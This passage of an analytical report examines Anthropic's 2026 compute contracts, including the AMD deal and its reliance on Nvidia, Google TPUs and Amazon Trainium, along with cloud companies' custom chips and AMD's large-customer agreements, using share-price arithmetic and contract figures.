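Too much else was affecting chip stocks on Wednesday to conclude from that day's trading that investors saw the deal as extra demand that would not hurt Nvidia. The chip index had ended the previous week more than 20% below its June record and then jumped 5.2% on Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus* (2026). On Wednesday the server maker Super Micro disclosed more than $60 billion of new orders in a single quarter, and its shares rose 19.8%, as Reuters' *Wall Street indexes dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus* (2026) reported. Strong server orders help Nvidia,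 whose chips go into many of those machines. Trading was also light, because investors were waiting for Alphabet's and Tesla's results that evening.

Arithmetic suggests that a small gain like AMD's 1.45% was about right, even if it looks disappointing for a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. AMD had roughly 1.6 billion shares, so at Tuesday's closing price of $544.43 the company was worth about $870 billion. If Anthropic bought $32 billion of hardware and AMD kept a quarter of that as profit, AMD would earn $8 billion, or less than 1% of its market value. Even investors who had heard no rumours and were certain that Anthropic would take the full 2 gigawatts would have had reason to lift the shares by only about 1%. A movement of that size is hard to detect in a week when the whole chip sector could rise 5% in a day.

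AMD's shares rose less per gigawatt after the July deal than after the OpenAI contract. They jumped 23.71% when AMD announced that contract in October 2025, according to investingLive (2025), and nearly 9% after the Meta deal in February, according to Fortune. The falling percentages overstate the drop in investors' enthusiasm, because the July deal was a third of the size of the OpenAI contract and AMD's share price had more than tripled since just before that announcement. The October jump was worth about $39 a share for 6 gigawatts, or $6.50 per gigawatt. The July rise was worth $7.90 a share for 2 gigawatts, or just under $4 per gigawatt, even before allowing for the general rise in chip shares on 22 July. One likely reason for the weaker reaction is that investors had already learned from the OpenAI contract that a leading AI developer was prepared to use AMD's chips on a very large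 scale.

Nvidia's share price is even harder to interpret, because the announcement contained two pieces of news for its shareholders. Anthropic expected to need an enormous amount of computing, which was good for every supplier, but it planned to buy some of it from AMD, which was bad for Nvidia if Nvidia would otherwise have received those orders. The share price reflects only the combined effect of both, along with everything else that happened that day.

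A real loss would also have been hard to see. If Nvidia lost the entire $32 billion over two years, that would be $16 billion a year, or about 4% of the $411 billion in revenue that analysts later expected for its current fiscal year. The rise in Nvidia's shares is a reason to doubt that investors feared a collapse in its sales, but it does not rule out a loss of this size.

Investors' first reactions were also a poor guide to Google's chip. Alphabet's shares had risen after Google unveiled it, according to the standfirst of Trabelsi's article. On Thursday, the day after the article appeared, they fell almost 15% as investors worried about the cost of the AI boom, SiliconANGLE reported.

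## How much did Anthropic rely on Nvidia before the deal?

In July 2026 Anthropic still ran much of its work on Nvidia's GPUs, but it had ordered far more capacity on Google's and Amazon's chips. In February, *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* (Oman Observer, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, said Anthropic relied heavily on Nvidia but was working to reduce that dependence. Anthropic's contracts are the best guide to how much it had reduced it.

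### Google's and Amazon's chips

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic agreed to build its models on Amazon's chips. The two companies then adapted the Trainium 2 chip for data centres that Anthropic uses for training and inference, including a large group in Indiana. In April 2026 they agreed on up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, worth more than $100 billion over ten years, according to InterCapital.

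Anthropic buys Google's TPUs as well as renting machines in Google's cloud. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, disclosed in December 2025 that it had sold Anthropic $10 billion of them and that Anthropic had ordered another $11 billion. The Oman Observer reported that Anthropic was installing them in data centres it was building with Fluidstack. Google had never before let a customer put TPUs in a building Google did not own. Anthropic wanted its own sites partly to keep partners from accessing its models. Google also promised to repay Fluidstack's debt if Fluidstack could not, the kind of backstop AMD later discussed with Anthropic.

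A further agreement in April 2026 covered about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs through Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can defer the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Broadcom normally charges 9% a year, compounded quarterly, so $1 billion of rent deferred for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion.

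### Where Anthropic got its Nvidia chips

Anthropic gets most of its Nvidia capacity from companies that buy the GPUs and rent them out. In its best-known agreement of this kind, announced on 18 November 2025, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia both promised to invest in Anthropic. Much of that capacity was probably still to come in July 2026, because Anthropic's minimum spending requirement with Microsoft took effect only in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

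SpaceX could supply computing sooner because its Colossus 1 data centre already existed when Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of it. InterCapital put the rent at $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that in full for May and June, SpaceX received $2.5 billion, or about 45% of the $5.6 billion that Forlini reported Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter. The rent may have started later or at a lower rate, so the true share was probably smaller.

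Anthropic seems to have paid a lot to get computing capacity quickly. If the $1.25 billion a month covers only the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, Anthropic is paying $50 million per megawatt a year. 22V Research (2026) put the equivalent figure for recent deals on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million. SpaceX's contract also lets either side leave at short notice, and providers usually charge extra for that.

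| Supplier and chip | Capacity (gigawatts) | Value known by July | Dates | Status on 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Trainium | Up to 5 | More than $100 billion | Ten years from 2026 | Partly delivered |
| Broadcom, Google TPU, first orders | About 1.3, estimated | $21 billion | Ordered in 2025 | Installation under way by February |
| Broadcom, Google TPU, April agreement | About 3.5 | No figure announced | 2027 to 2031 | Contracted |
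| Microsoft Azure, Nvidia GPUs | 1, assumed | $30 billion | Signed November 2025 | Contracted |
| SpaceX Colossus 1, Nvidia GPUs | 0.3 | $1.25 billion a month | From May 2026 | Already built |
| AMD, Instinct MI450 | Up to 2 | No figure announced | From the first half of 2027 | Announced that day |
| Meta, rented capacity | – | Up to $10 billion | Two years | Discussed |
| Samsung, Anthropic's own chip | – | – | – | Discussed |

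The estimate for the first TPU orders is $21 billion divided by $16 billion per gigawatt, the hardware price assumed above for AMD's racks. The Azure figure is only a guess at the scale.

### AMD's share

The five existing contracts in the table total about 11.1 gigawatts. AMD's 2 gigawatts raise that to 13.1, which gives AMD a 15% share and lowers Nvidia's from 12% to 10%, though Anthropic keeps all its Nvidia chips. If AMD delivers just the first gigawatt, the only one with a start date, its share is 8%. These percentages are probably too high, because the table leaves out a large contract for hosting on Google's cloud and various smaller suppliers.

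Chips also differ in how much work they do per watt. Suppose Trainium did half as much work per watt as AMD's chips and the other chips matched AMD's. Amazon's 5 gigawatts would then count as 2.5, and AMD's share of the useful work would rise to 19%. If instead the TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs did 50% more work per watt than AMD's chips, AMD's share would fall to 12%. Both ratios are invented, and the real ones depend on the model and on how well engineers have tuned its code for each chip.

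### The prospectus figures

In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's share-listing documents and published its figures in a story that KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, and the amounts for each partner add up to almost exactly that total.

| Partner | Amount in the draft | Share of the total |
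|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, equipment leases | $161.2 billion | 31% |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | 21% |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 21% |
| SpaceX, Nvidia-based capacity | Up to $84.5 billion | 16% |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | 6% |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | 4% |

Google and Broadcom together account for just over half. Most of that is probably for TPUs, although Google's cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX and Microsoft, the two partners most closely tied to Nvidia's chips, account for 22%.

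AMD's share is much smaller in dollars than in gigawatts, partly because the contracts cover different things. A cloud contract includes the building, electricity and staff for up to ten years, while AMD's figure may cover little more than the hardware. That figure, more than $20 billion for up to 2 gigawatts, also falls in the lower part of the $19 billion to $50 billion range estimated above.

In the draft, Anthropic described about 80% of the $518 billion as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, which is 80% of the total. That leaves SpaceX, whose agreements are largely cancelable, and AMD. So Anthropic probably did not count the AMD capacity among its unavoidable payments, which supports the earlier inference that "up to 2 gigawatts" describes a plan more than a binding order.

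A total of $517 billion circulated in September. It appears to come from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, about deals with SpaceX, Google and others. The figure is close to the draft's total, but it adds up 11 months of deals, while Anthropic's draft lists six partners, so the two may not cover the same contracts. The prospectus is the better source, and its total kept growing. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Anthropic's 10 November amendment reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. AMD's $20 billion would be about 2% of that.

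### The risks Anthropic described

In the draft, Anthropic warned investors about its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three supply it with computing power, own its shares, buy its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic wrote that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. According to Forlini, Anthropic also warned that the three companies could put their own need for chips first and learn about its business from how much computing it orders.

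Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end the three cloud agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right. It can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. The Nvidia machines at SpaceX are much easier to give up, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027.

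By moving work from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, Anthropic exchanged some dependence on a chipmaker for dependence on two competitors. AMD sells chips and has no rival to Claude to protect, which makes it more useful to Anthropic than the size of its contract suggests. But Anthropic will reportedly lease some of the AMD racks through cloud companies, so it will still need their cooperation for those racks. It is also leasing its own data centres, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, to depend less on the big three cloud companies.

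### Nvidia as supplier and investor

In the November 2025 agreement, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Both companies invested part of their share in February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At that valuation, the full $10 billion would have bought Nvidia about 2.6% of Anthropic.

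Nvidia's money can come back to it through Microsoft. Nvidia buys Anthropic's shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for Azure, and Microsoft buys GPUs from Nvidia. Only part of the Azure bill reaches Nvidia, because Microsoft also pays for buildings and power and takes a profit. Nvidia's pledge equalled a third of Anthropic's original Azure commitment, while AMD's $5 billion is less than a quarter of the value Anthropic put on its AMD capacity. By this rough measure, Nvidia offered Anthropic at least as much support as AMD did, so AMD's investment alone is not evidence that AMD had to buy a customer that Nvidia could win on merit.

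Because Nvidia is a step removed from Anthropic, its public filings contain little about the relationship. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Nvidia had named Anthropic only once, in its quarterly report of November 2025.

As a shareholder, Nvidia gains when Anthropic grows, even if it does so using TPUs. But the stake would make up for very little lost business, so Nvidia still has reason to compete for Anthropic's orders. Suppose Anthropic moved 1 gigawatt of orders elsewhere, and Nvidia would have charged $16 billion for them, the price assumed for AMD's hardware. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would lose $12 billion of gross profit. A 2.6% stake would gain that much only if Anthropic's value rose by about $460 billion.

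Anthropic still signed its largest contracts for other companies' chips in the months after Nvidia pledged to invest in it. It also grew more critical of Nvidia for selling chips to China, the Oman Observer article reported.

Google and Amazon have also tied their funding of Anthropic to its computing. Under the April agreement, Amazon will provide up to $15 billion of extra financing in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to Zinner. AMD's pledge to buy shares as Anthropic deploys AMD racks works in much the same way.

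### Running one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic can copy a trained model's parameters to any machine. Most of the work lies in the software that uses them.

Engineers first have to rewrite or retune the kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest arithmetic. A TPU passes large blocks of numbers through a grid of multipliers, while a GPU divides the work among thousands of small threads, so code tuned for one may run inefficiently on the other. Engineers then have to decide how to split the model across chips. A model whose parameters fill the memory of 8 chips of one kind may need 16 of another, and the chips will exchange different amounts of data at different times.

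Testing is hard because two chips can both work correctly and still give different answers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, and the order varies between chips. When two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Engineers have to work out whether a changed answer comes from harmless rounding or a bug, and check again whenever the model or the chip's software changes.

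Anthropic has built software that decides where each job runs across Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that this took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini reported. The software lowers Anthropic's costs and makes it easier to add a supplier, since a new chip joins an existing system.

Anthropic is large enough to afford the engineering. If AMD's chips needed 200 extra engineers at $1 million a year each, Anthropic would spend $1 billion over five years, or 5% of $20 billion. AMD's machines would then have to be at least 5% cheaper for the same work, or available when others were not. A company ordering $200 million of chips could not justify the same team at any plausible discount. The figure of 200 engineers is a guess, and Anthropic may lose more by giving up whatever else they could have built than by paying them.

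The mix of Anthropic's computing work also limits how quickly a new chip can take over. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of the rest went to research and development. A chip that could only serve customers would therefore have competed for less than $3 billion of that spending. Research also involves running models, so such a chip might do some of that work too, but Anthropic still has good reason to want AMD's chips for training.

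### A chip of its own

According to TechNews' *Anthropic 自研晶片有譜？* (2026), Reuters reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was also considering designing its own chip to cope with the chip shortage, and The Information reported in early July that the company had approached Samsung. These talks may explain why Wallstreetcn listed Samsung among Anthropic's suppliers three weeks later. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the project was at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design.

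By 7 August, Anthropic seemed to have moved on to jointly designing an inference chip, with Samsung as the reported manufacturer (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). The apparent aim was to make inference cheaper without trying to match the fastest chips (Liu, 2026, *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*).

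A custom chip would threaten Nvidia more directly than the AMD deal does, because Anthropic would have paid for the design and would want to use it wherever possible. It would also compete with AMD for inference work. But the chip was still being designed in August, too late to ease the 2026 shortage, and Anthropic may still drop it.

### A fourth supplier

The AMD deal added a fourth large source of chips, but Anthropic did not move away from Nvidia and arranged to use more of its chips in the following months. The draft prospectus, which already included the AMD agreement, put spending on SpaceX's Nvidia machines at up to $84.5 billion. By October, after further deals, this had risen to $120.5 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in the November prospectus. The two increases total $49.5 billion, more than twice the $20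 billion listed for AMD in the draft. Anthropic had also signed a six-year, $10 billion deal for 133 megawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in Norway, which Forkast reported in August.

Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing may still shrink, mainly because of Google's chips. 22V Research expects Nvidia's share to peak in 2027 and chips from Broadcom to exceed 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. That is one analyst's forecast, but it fits the contracts, since Broadcom's leases alone are worth about eight times the AMD capacity.

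AMD could begin to replace some Nvidia chips in 2027. Anthropic expects to have all its SpaceX capacity by December 2026, at a rent of about $3.1 billion a month. It can start giving notice in early 2027, and AMD's first racks should arrive in the first half of that year. If AMD's racks work well and demand for Claude has slowed, Anthropic could hand back Nvidia machines and keep AMD's. If it still needs more computing capacity, it will probably keep both.

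## How far have the cloud companies got with their own chips?

By late 2026 Google and Amazon were running their own AI chips on a very large scale and renting them to outside customers. Google had also begun selling TPU systems for use in other companies' data centers, and Amazon planned to do the same with Trainium at the end of 2027. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had started later. All five were still buying or renting Nvidia's chips.

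### Why a custom chip can be cheaper

A company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit. An Nvidia accelerator that sells for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75% costs about $10,000 to make. Suppose a cloud company can get its own chip for $8,000, including a fee for a design partner such as Broadcom, and the chip does half as much work as Nvidia's. Two of them replace one Nvidia chip for $16,000, saving $24,000. If the design and its software cost $2 billion, the company breaks even after replacing about 83,000 Nvidia chips.

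Everything in this example except the margin is a guess, and two chips may also need more power and space than one. But it shows why only very large companies try. A company that needed 20,000 Nvidia chips would save $480 million but lose about $1.5 billion overall after paying $2 billion for the design. Amazon reported in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. At that volume, a $2 billion design would cost about $1,400 per chip.

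The company can also fit the chip to its own models. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that buys a graphics card for inference and leaves its rendering circuits idle. A company that designs its own chip can omit those circuits to save money, or use the space for something useful. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs now contain little graphics hardware, so this saving is small. The company probably gains more by choosing the amount of memory and the kind of network its models need. Google now makes one TPU for training, the 8t, and another for inference, the 8i.

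Amazon said that customers using Trainium or Graviton, its general-purpose server processor, saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Wallstreetcn reported from the company's earnings call. Amazon's chip revenue was running at more than $6 billion a quarter by then, so customers paid perhaps 25% less than the alternatives would have cost. That estimate is rough because it relies on Amazon's own assumptions about the alternatives. Some of the saving also came from Graviton, which competes with Intel's and AMD's processors and has little to do with Nvidia.

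Amazon keeps part of the benefit. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the same call that running on its own chip is "more cost-effective for ourselves because we own it" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

### What the designer gives up

A new chip takes years to design, test and manufacture, so its designers have to guess what models will look like when it arrives, and they can guess wrong. Jassy, making a point about AI models, said that many people once expected Google's TensorFlow to become the dominant framework for writing AI programs, but PyTorch is now much bigger. A chip company that had written its software only for TensorFlow would have had to redo much of that work.

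Delays can also erase a custom chip's cost advantage. Suppose a chip is designed to do a job for 60% of what the job costs on Nvidia's current chip, but it arrives a year late. If Nvidia's next generation has halved the cost of the job by then, Nvidia is cheaper, at 50% of the original cost against 60%. Nvidia aims to release a new generation every year, while Microsoft introduced its first Maia accelerator in November 2023 and its second, Maia 200, in January 2026.

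A cloud company with its own chip also has to write and maintain the compilers, libraries and debugging tools that Nvidia's customers get with CUDA. Nvidia spreads that expense over the whole market, while a cloud company can spread it only over its own use and the customers it persuades to move their code. If it builds more chips than it needs, the extra ones will be harder to rent out than Nvidia's GPUs, which most AI engineers already know how to use.

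### Google's TPU becomes a product

Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud since 2017. In October 2026 Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said it had more than "100 significant TPU customers" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). He said demand was growing among AI developers, financial institutions and other large businesses. The number of customers is weak evidence of how much they order, since Anthropic alone may order more than dozens of smaller customers combined.

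The bigger change is that customers can now put TPUs in their own data centres. Google first allowed this for Anthropic and has since made it a regular part of its business. Oracle and the infrastructure provider Crux AI have also agreed with Google to offer TPU systems to their customers. Google supplies the chips with storage, optical networking, compilers and other software. A buyer that wants a rack-scale system from a company other than Nvidia can therefore consider Google as well as AMD.

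Google has not said how much it earns from selling TPU systems. Google Cloud's revenue rose from $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.7 billion a year later. Kurian called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth but said growth was very strong even without them. If system sales accounted for a fifth of the increase, they brought in about $3 billion in the quarter, not counting what Google earned by renting out TPUs in its own cloud.

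The Oman Observer article put 2025 revenue from TPUs in the tens of billions of dollars. It based this on Broadcom's disclosure of Anthropic's orders, but one of those orders was new in December 2025, so some of the revenue probably belongs to 2026.

### Frozen v2, the chip in the "rebellion" article

On Monday 20 July, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google was planning a chip called Frozen v2 to run its Gemini models more efficiently. Tuoi Tre News carried a Reuters summary of the report, *Google plans new chip to run Gemini models more efficiently* (2026). A Google Cloud spokesperson said only that the company's teams were constantly experimenting and that it designed its hardware and software together. Trabelsi's Globes article about a "rebellion" against Nvidia almost certainly refers to Frozen v2 when it says that Google had revealed a chip that week to make Gemini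 more efficient, but Google had not announced Frozen v2.

Google plans to build parts of the Gemini model into the chip's circuits. An ordinary accelerator stores a model's parameters in memory and has to keep fetching them as it generates an answer, which takes time and a lot of energy. Parameters built into the circuits don't have to be fetched, and they also make the arithmetic simpler. A circuit that can multiply by any number is fairly large, but one that only multiplies by 4 just moves the binary digits two places to the left.

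The drawback of building a model into a chip is that nobody can change the circuits after the chip is made. Google releases new versions of Gemini far more often than it replaces its data-centre chips, so a chip with a whole model fixed in it would soon be running an old version. Google could instead fix only the features it expects to keep from one version to the next. Google's engineers were still deciding how much of the model to build in, according to Tuoi Tre News.

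Google reportedly wants Frozen v2 to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per unit of power as its latest custom chips, called TPUs. At that rate, 100 megawatts of Frozen v2 could serve as many Gemini users as 600 megawatts to 1 gigawatt of today's TPUs. But Google plans to deploy the chip in 2028 at the earliest, and TPUs will have improved by then. If their efficiency doubles, the advantage falls to 3 to 5 times. That would still be very large, but the chip's design is unfinished and it may miss its target.

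Alphabet's shares rose on the news. Reuters reported a gain of 3.3% in early trading, while SiliconANGLE reported 1.5% that evening, probably because the shares lost some of their early gain during the day. Either rise is large for an unannounced chip that is at least a year and a half away.

Frozen v2 would take little work directly from Nvidia, because Google already runs Gemini on TPUs. But it could hurt Nvidia indirectly by freeing TPUs that Google could rent or sell to outside customers, some of whom would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. In July, Google was so short of computing capacity that its cloud division was turning outside customers down.

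### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon started work on AI chips about three years after Google. Trainium 2 was less powerful than Google's or Nvidia's chips, according to the Oman Observer article, so Amazon installed twice as many in each data centre and hoped to get more computing from the same electricity. This makes sense when the chips are cheap, but it means that the 1.4 million figure cannot be compared directly with a count of Nvidia's GPUs.

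Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. That figure has grown quickly, but its definition changed during that time.

| Results for | Annual run rate | Chips included |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | More than $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| First quarter of 2026 | More than $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
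| Second quarter of 2026 | More than $25 billion | "Chips business" |

Nitro chips handle networking, storage and security in Amazon's servers. Amazon included them in the first-quarter figure, so part of the apparent doubling came from counting more products. Only Trainium competes with Nvidia's accelerators, and Amazon has not said how much of the total came from Trainium. The share was probably substantial, since Jassy had said Trainium earned "multiple billions" in 2025 and an Amazon vice president said in early 2026 that chip revenue was growing by 150% every three months. That pace cannot have lasted across the whole business, which grew by about 25% between the first and second quarters.

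By early 2026, Trainium2 handled most of the inference on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. This is the strongest evidence that Trainium replaces Nvidia's chips in practice. Bedrock's customers pay for a model's answers and rarely need to care which chip produces them, so Amazon can move their work to Trainium without asking them to rewrite code.

Customers who rent the machines directly are harder to win. Anthropic and OpenAI have made by far the largest commitments Amazon has disclosed, and OpenAI's is for about 2 gigawatts. Several start-ups and larger companies such as Uber and Pinterest have also signed up, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's commitment is a poor test of whether Trainium can win a customer on merit.

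In July, Jassy said there was a "real chance" that Amazon would sell Trainium to data centres it does not run. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that this was the first time he had suggested it. By October he had given a date, the end of 2027, and said the reason was that customers had asked. Revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton together had grown more than twentyfold in a year.

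### A dead end at Annapurna Labs

Amazon's engineers have also had trouble getting their chip to perform at its best. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that Amazon bought in 2015, leads Amazon's effort to compete with Nvidia's GPUs. Nafea Bshara, one of Annapurna's founders, admitted in the Globes interview *We Reached a Dead End* (Gilead, 1 December 2026) that the engineers had reached "a dead end". Annapurna's team then used AI coding agents to create two new management tools, which significantly improved the chip's performance.

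Bshara's account suggests that Amazon's software had not been getting all it could out of the hardware. This is a common problem for chips with few users. Thousands of outside engineers have spent years making programs run faster on Nvidia's GPUs, but Amazon has had to do most of this work itself for Trainium. AI agents could narrow the gap, because they let a small team try far more versions of a program than it could write by hand. AMD and Anthropic hope for the same from their joint work on ROCm.

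Nvidia can use such agents too. But an agent that speeds up every chip's software by the same proportion would help Nvidia's rivals more, because it would also make it easier to move code off CUDA.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have made less progress. In February 2026 the Oman Observer article listed Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had spent years trying to compete with Nvidia, but described Amazon and Google as the toughest competition. Microsoft designed Maia 200 mainly for inference, so even after a successful launch it would still need other chips for much of its training.

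Meta introduced its MTIA chip in 2023 and a second generation in 2024. It built both to rank posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Ranking suits a first custom chip because Meta does an enormous amount of it and controls all the software. But ranking models differ from the large language models that drive most demand for Nvidia's GPUs, so success at ranking is only partial evidence that MTIA can replace those GPUs.

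OpenAI has the most ambitious plan. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. That is larger than its 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD and five times its commitment to Amazon's Trainium chips. But OpenAI had never made a chip, while AMD and Amazon were already delivering theirs, so the 10-gigawatt target is weak evidence of how much computing OpenAI will run on its own chips.

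### They still buy from Nvidia

Nvidia was still the main supplier to Google and Amazon in February 2026. Meta arranged to buy millions of Nvidia's chips that month, and Microsoft was renting Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic.

A cloud company has good reasons to keep buying Nvidia's GPUs even when its own chip works well. It can choose the chip for its own products, but customers who rent machines often have code written for CUDA and will go to another cloud if they can't get Nvidia's GPUs. The shortage is another reason, since Amazon can install every Trainium chip it gets and still want more GPUs. Jassy said in October, Millward reported, that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. That pace comes to about 2.25 million accelerators a year, presumably including Nvidia's.

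### Estimating the share of custom chips

The Oman Observer article put Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips at 92%, without saying who made the estimate or how. That share doesn't fit well with the article's other figures. Nvidia earned nearly $200 billion from AI chips in 2025, so a 92% share would leave about $17 billion for all other suppliers, but TPUs alone supposedly brought in at least $20 billion. The estimate may leave out some custom chips, or the TPU figure may include orders for later years.

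Revenue is also a misleading measure of how much computing has moved to custom chips, because Nvidia's price includes a large profit and a company that makes its own chips pays much less. Suppose Nvidia sells $200 billion of chips that cost $50 billion to make, while cloud companies pay $20 billion for custom chips that cost $10 billion to make. Custom chips then account for 9% of the spending but 17% of the manufacturing cost. If each dollar of manufacturing buys about the same amount of computing, they also provide about 17% of the computing.

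For the same reason, Nvidia can lose more revenue than its rivals gain. In the earlier example, a cloud company spends $16,000 on two of its own chips instead of buying a $40,000 GPU.

### Custom chips or AMD?

Custom chips were a bigger threat to Nvidia than AMD was in 2026. Amazon's chip business alone brought in more than $6 billion a quarter, close to the $6.7 billion from AMD's whole data-centre division. Both figures include ordinary server processors. The comparison is imperfect, because AMD sells its chips once, while Amazon does not yet sell Trainium and earns its money over years by renting out machines. But the total for custom chips also includes Google's TPU business.

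The cloud companies' own chips would also be harder for Nvidia to displace if demand fell. Once a company has paid for a design, each further chip costs it only the manufacturing and the partner's fee. To match that in the example above, Nvidia would have to cut its price from $40,000 to $16,000. A cloud company with too much capacity would therefore have good reason to cancel GPUs first and keep ordering its own chip. AMD, like Nvidia, needs to make a profit, so Nvidia might win an order back from AMD with a smaller price cut.

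AMD can reach customers that the cloud companies cannot. Many companies are too small to design a chip and may not want to depend on Google or Amazon, which also compete with some of them. Microsoft and Meta are also unlikely to build their main AI services on a rival's chip if they can avoid it. Both have ordered from AMD while developing their own chips.

Google and Amazon are starting to compete with Nvidia and AMD to sell chips to other companies. A data-centre owner can already buy Google's TPU systems and may be able to buy Amazon's Trainium by the end of 2027, when AMD will be installing Helios racks for Anthropic and others. If Amazon does sell it, Nvidia would face three large rivals selling chips, and AMD would have to compete with two companies that can afford to sell theirs cheaply because they have already recovered the design costs by using the chips themselves.

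## Which large customers has AMD won, and on what terms?

By December 2026 AMD had agreements to supply OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic with up to 14 gigawatts of accelerators in total. OpenAI and Meta can earn AMD shares for almost nothing as they buy accelerators. AMD is also buying shares in Anthropic and, since October, in Meta. Oracle and Microsoft are also installing AMD's Helios racks.

### The contracts in order

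OpenAI was the first, with an agreement AMD (2025) announced on 6 October 2025 for 6 gigawatts of chips over several generations. The first gigawatt, of MI450s, was to start in the second half of 2026. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, expected the agreement to bring in "tens of billions of dollars in revenue". AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, shows that OpenAI committed to buy only the first gigawatt, though it has an incentive to buy the other five.

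AMD listed $222 million of long-term contract revenue in June 2026, far less than a binding commitment for even one gigawatt is worth. AMD's accounts evidently leave such commitments out, so the figure is weak evidence of how firm its agreements are. The draft prospectus is better evidence on the Anthropic deal.

Oracle announced in the same autumn that it would offer the first Helios-based AI supercluster that outside customers could rent (AMD, 2025). Some of Oracle's racks may also count towards OpenAI's 6 gigawatts, because OpenAI's contract includes chips that approved third parties buy on its behalf.

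Meta signed in February 2026, also for up to 6 gigawatts. For the first gigawatt, AMD (2026) planned to start shipping a Meta-specific version of the MI450 in the second half of the year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the chips were for inference and called the deal an important step "as we diversify our compute". Meta also made a binding commitment to buy, according to a copy of the filing at Boardroom Alpha (2026).

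MarketBeat reported that Hu said the Meta deal would bring in "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". *On the eve of Nvidia earnings, AMD wows Wall Street* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported an estimate of more than $100 billion for the whole agreement. That is about $17 billion per gigawatt, close to the $16 billion assumed above for Anthropic's hardware.

In October 2026 Meta announced that it would raise $95 billion for AI infrastructure. A day later Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion and AMD $1 billion, according to *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (Kanchwala). Meta was expanding its use of both companies' chips at the same time, as *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) also reported. AMD's investment is only about 1% of what Meta hoped to raise, so it is very unlikely to have determined whether Meta could afford the chips.

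| Customer | Announced | Capacity (gigawatts) | Planned start | What AMD offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Up to 6 | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million shares |
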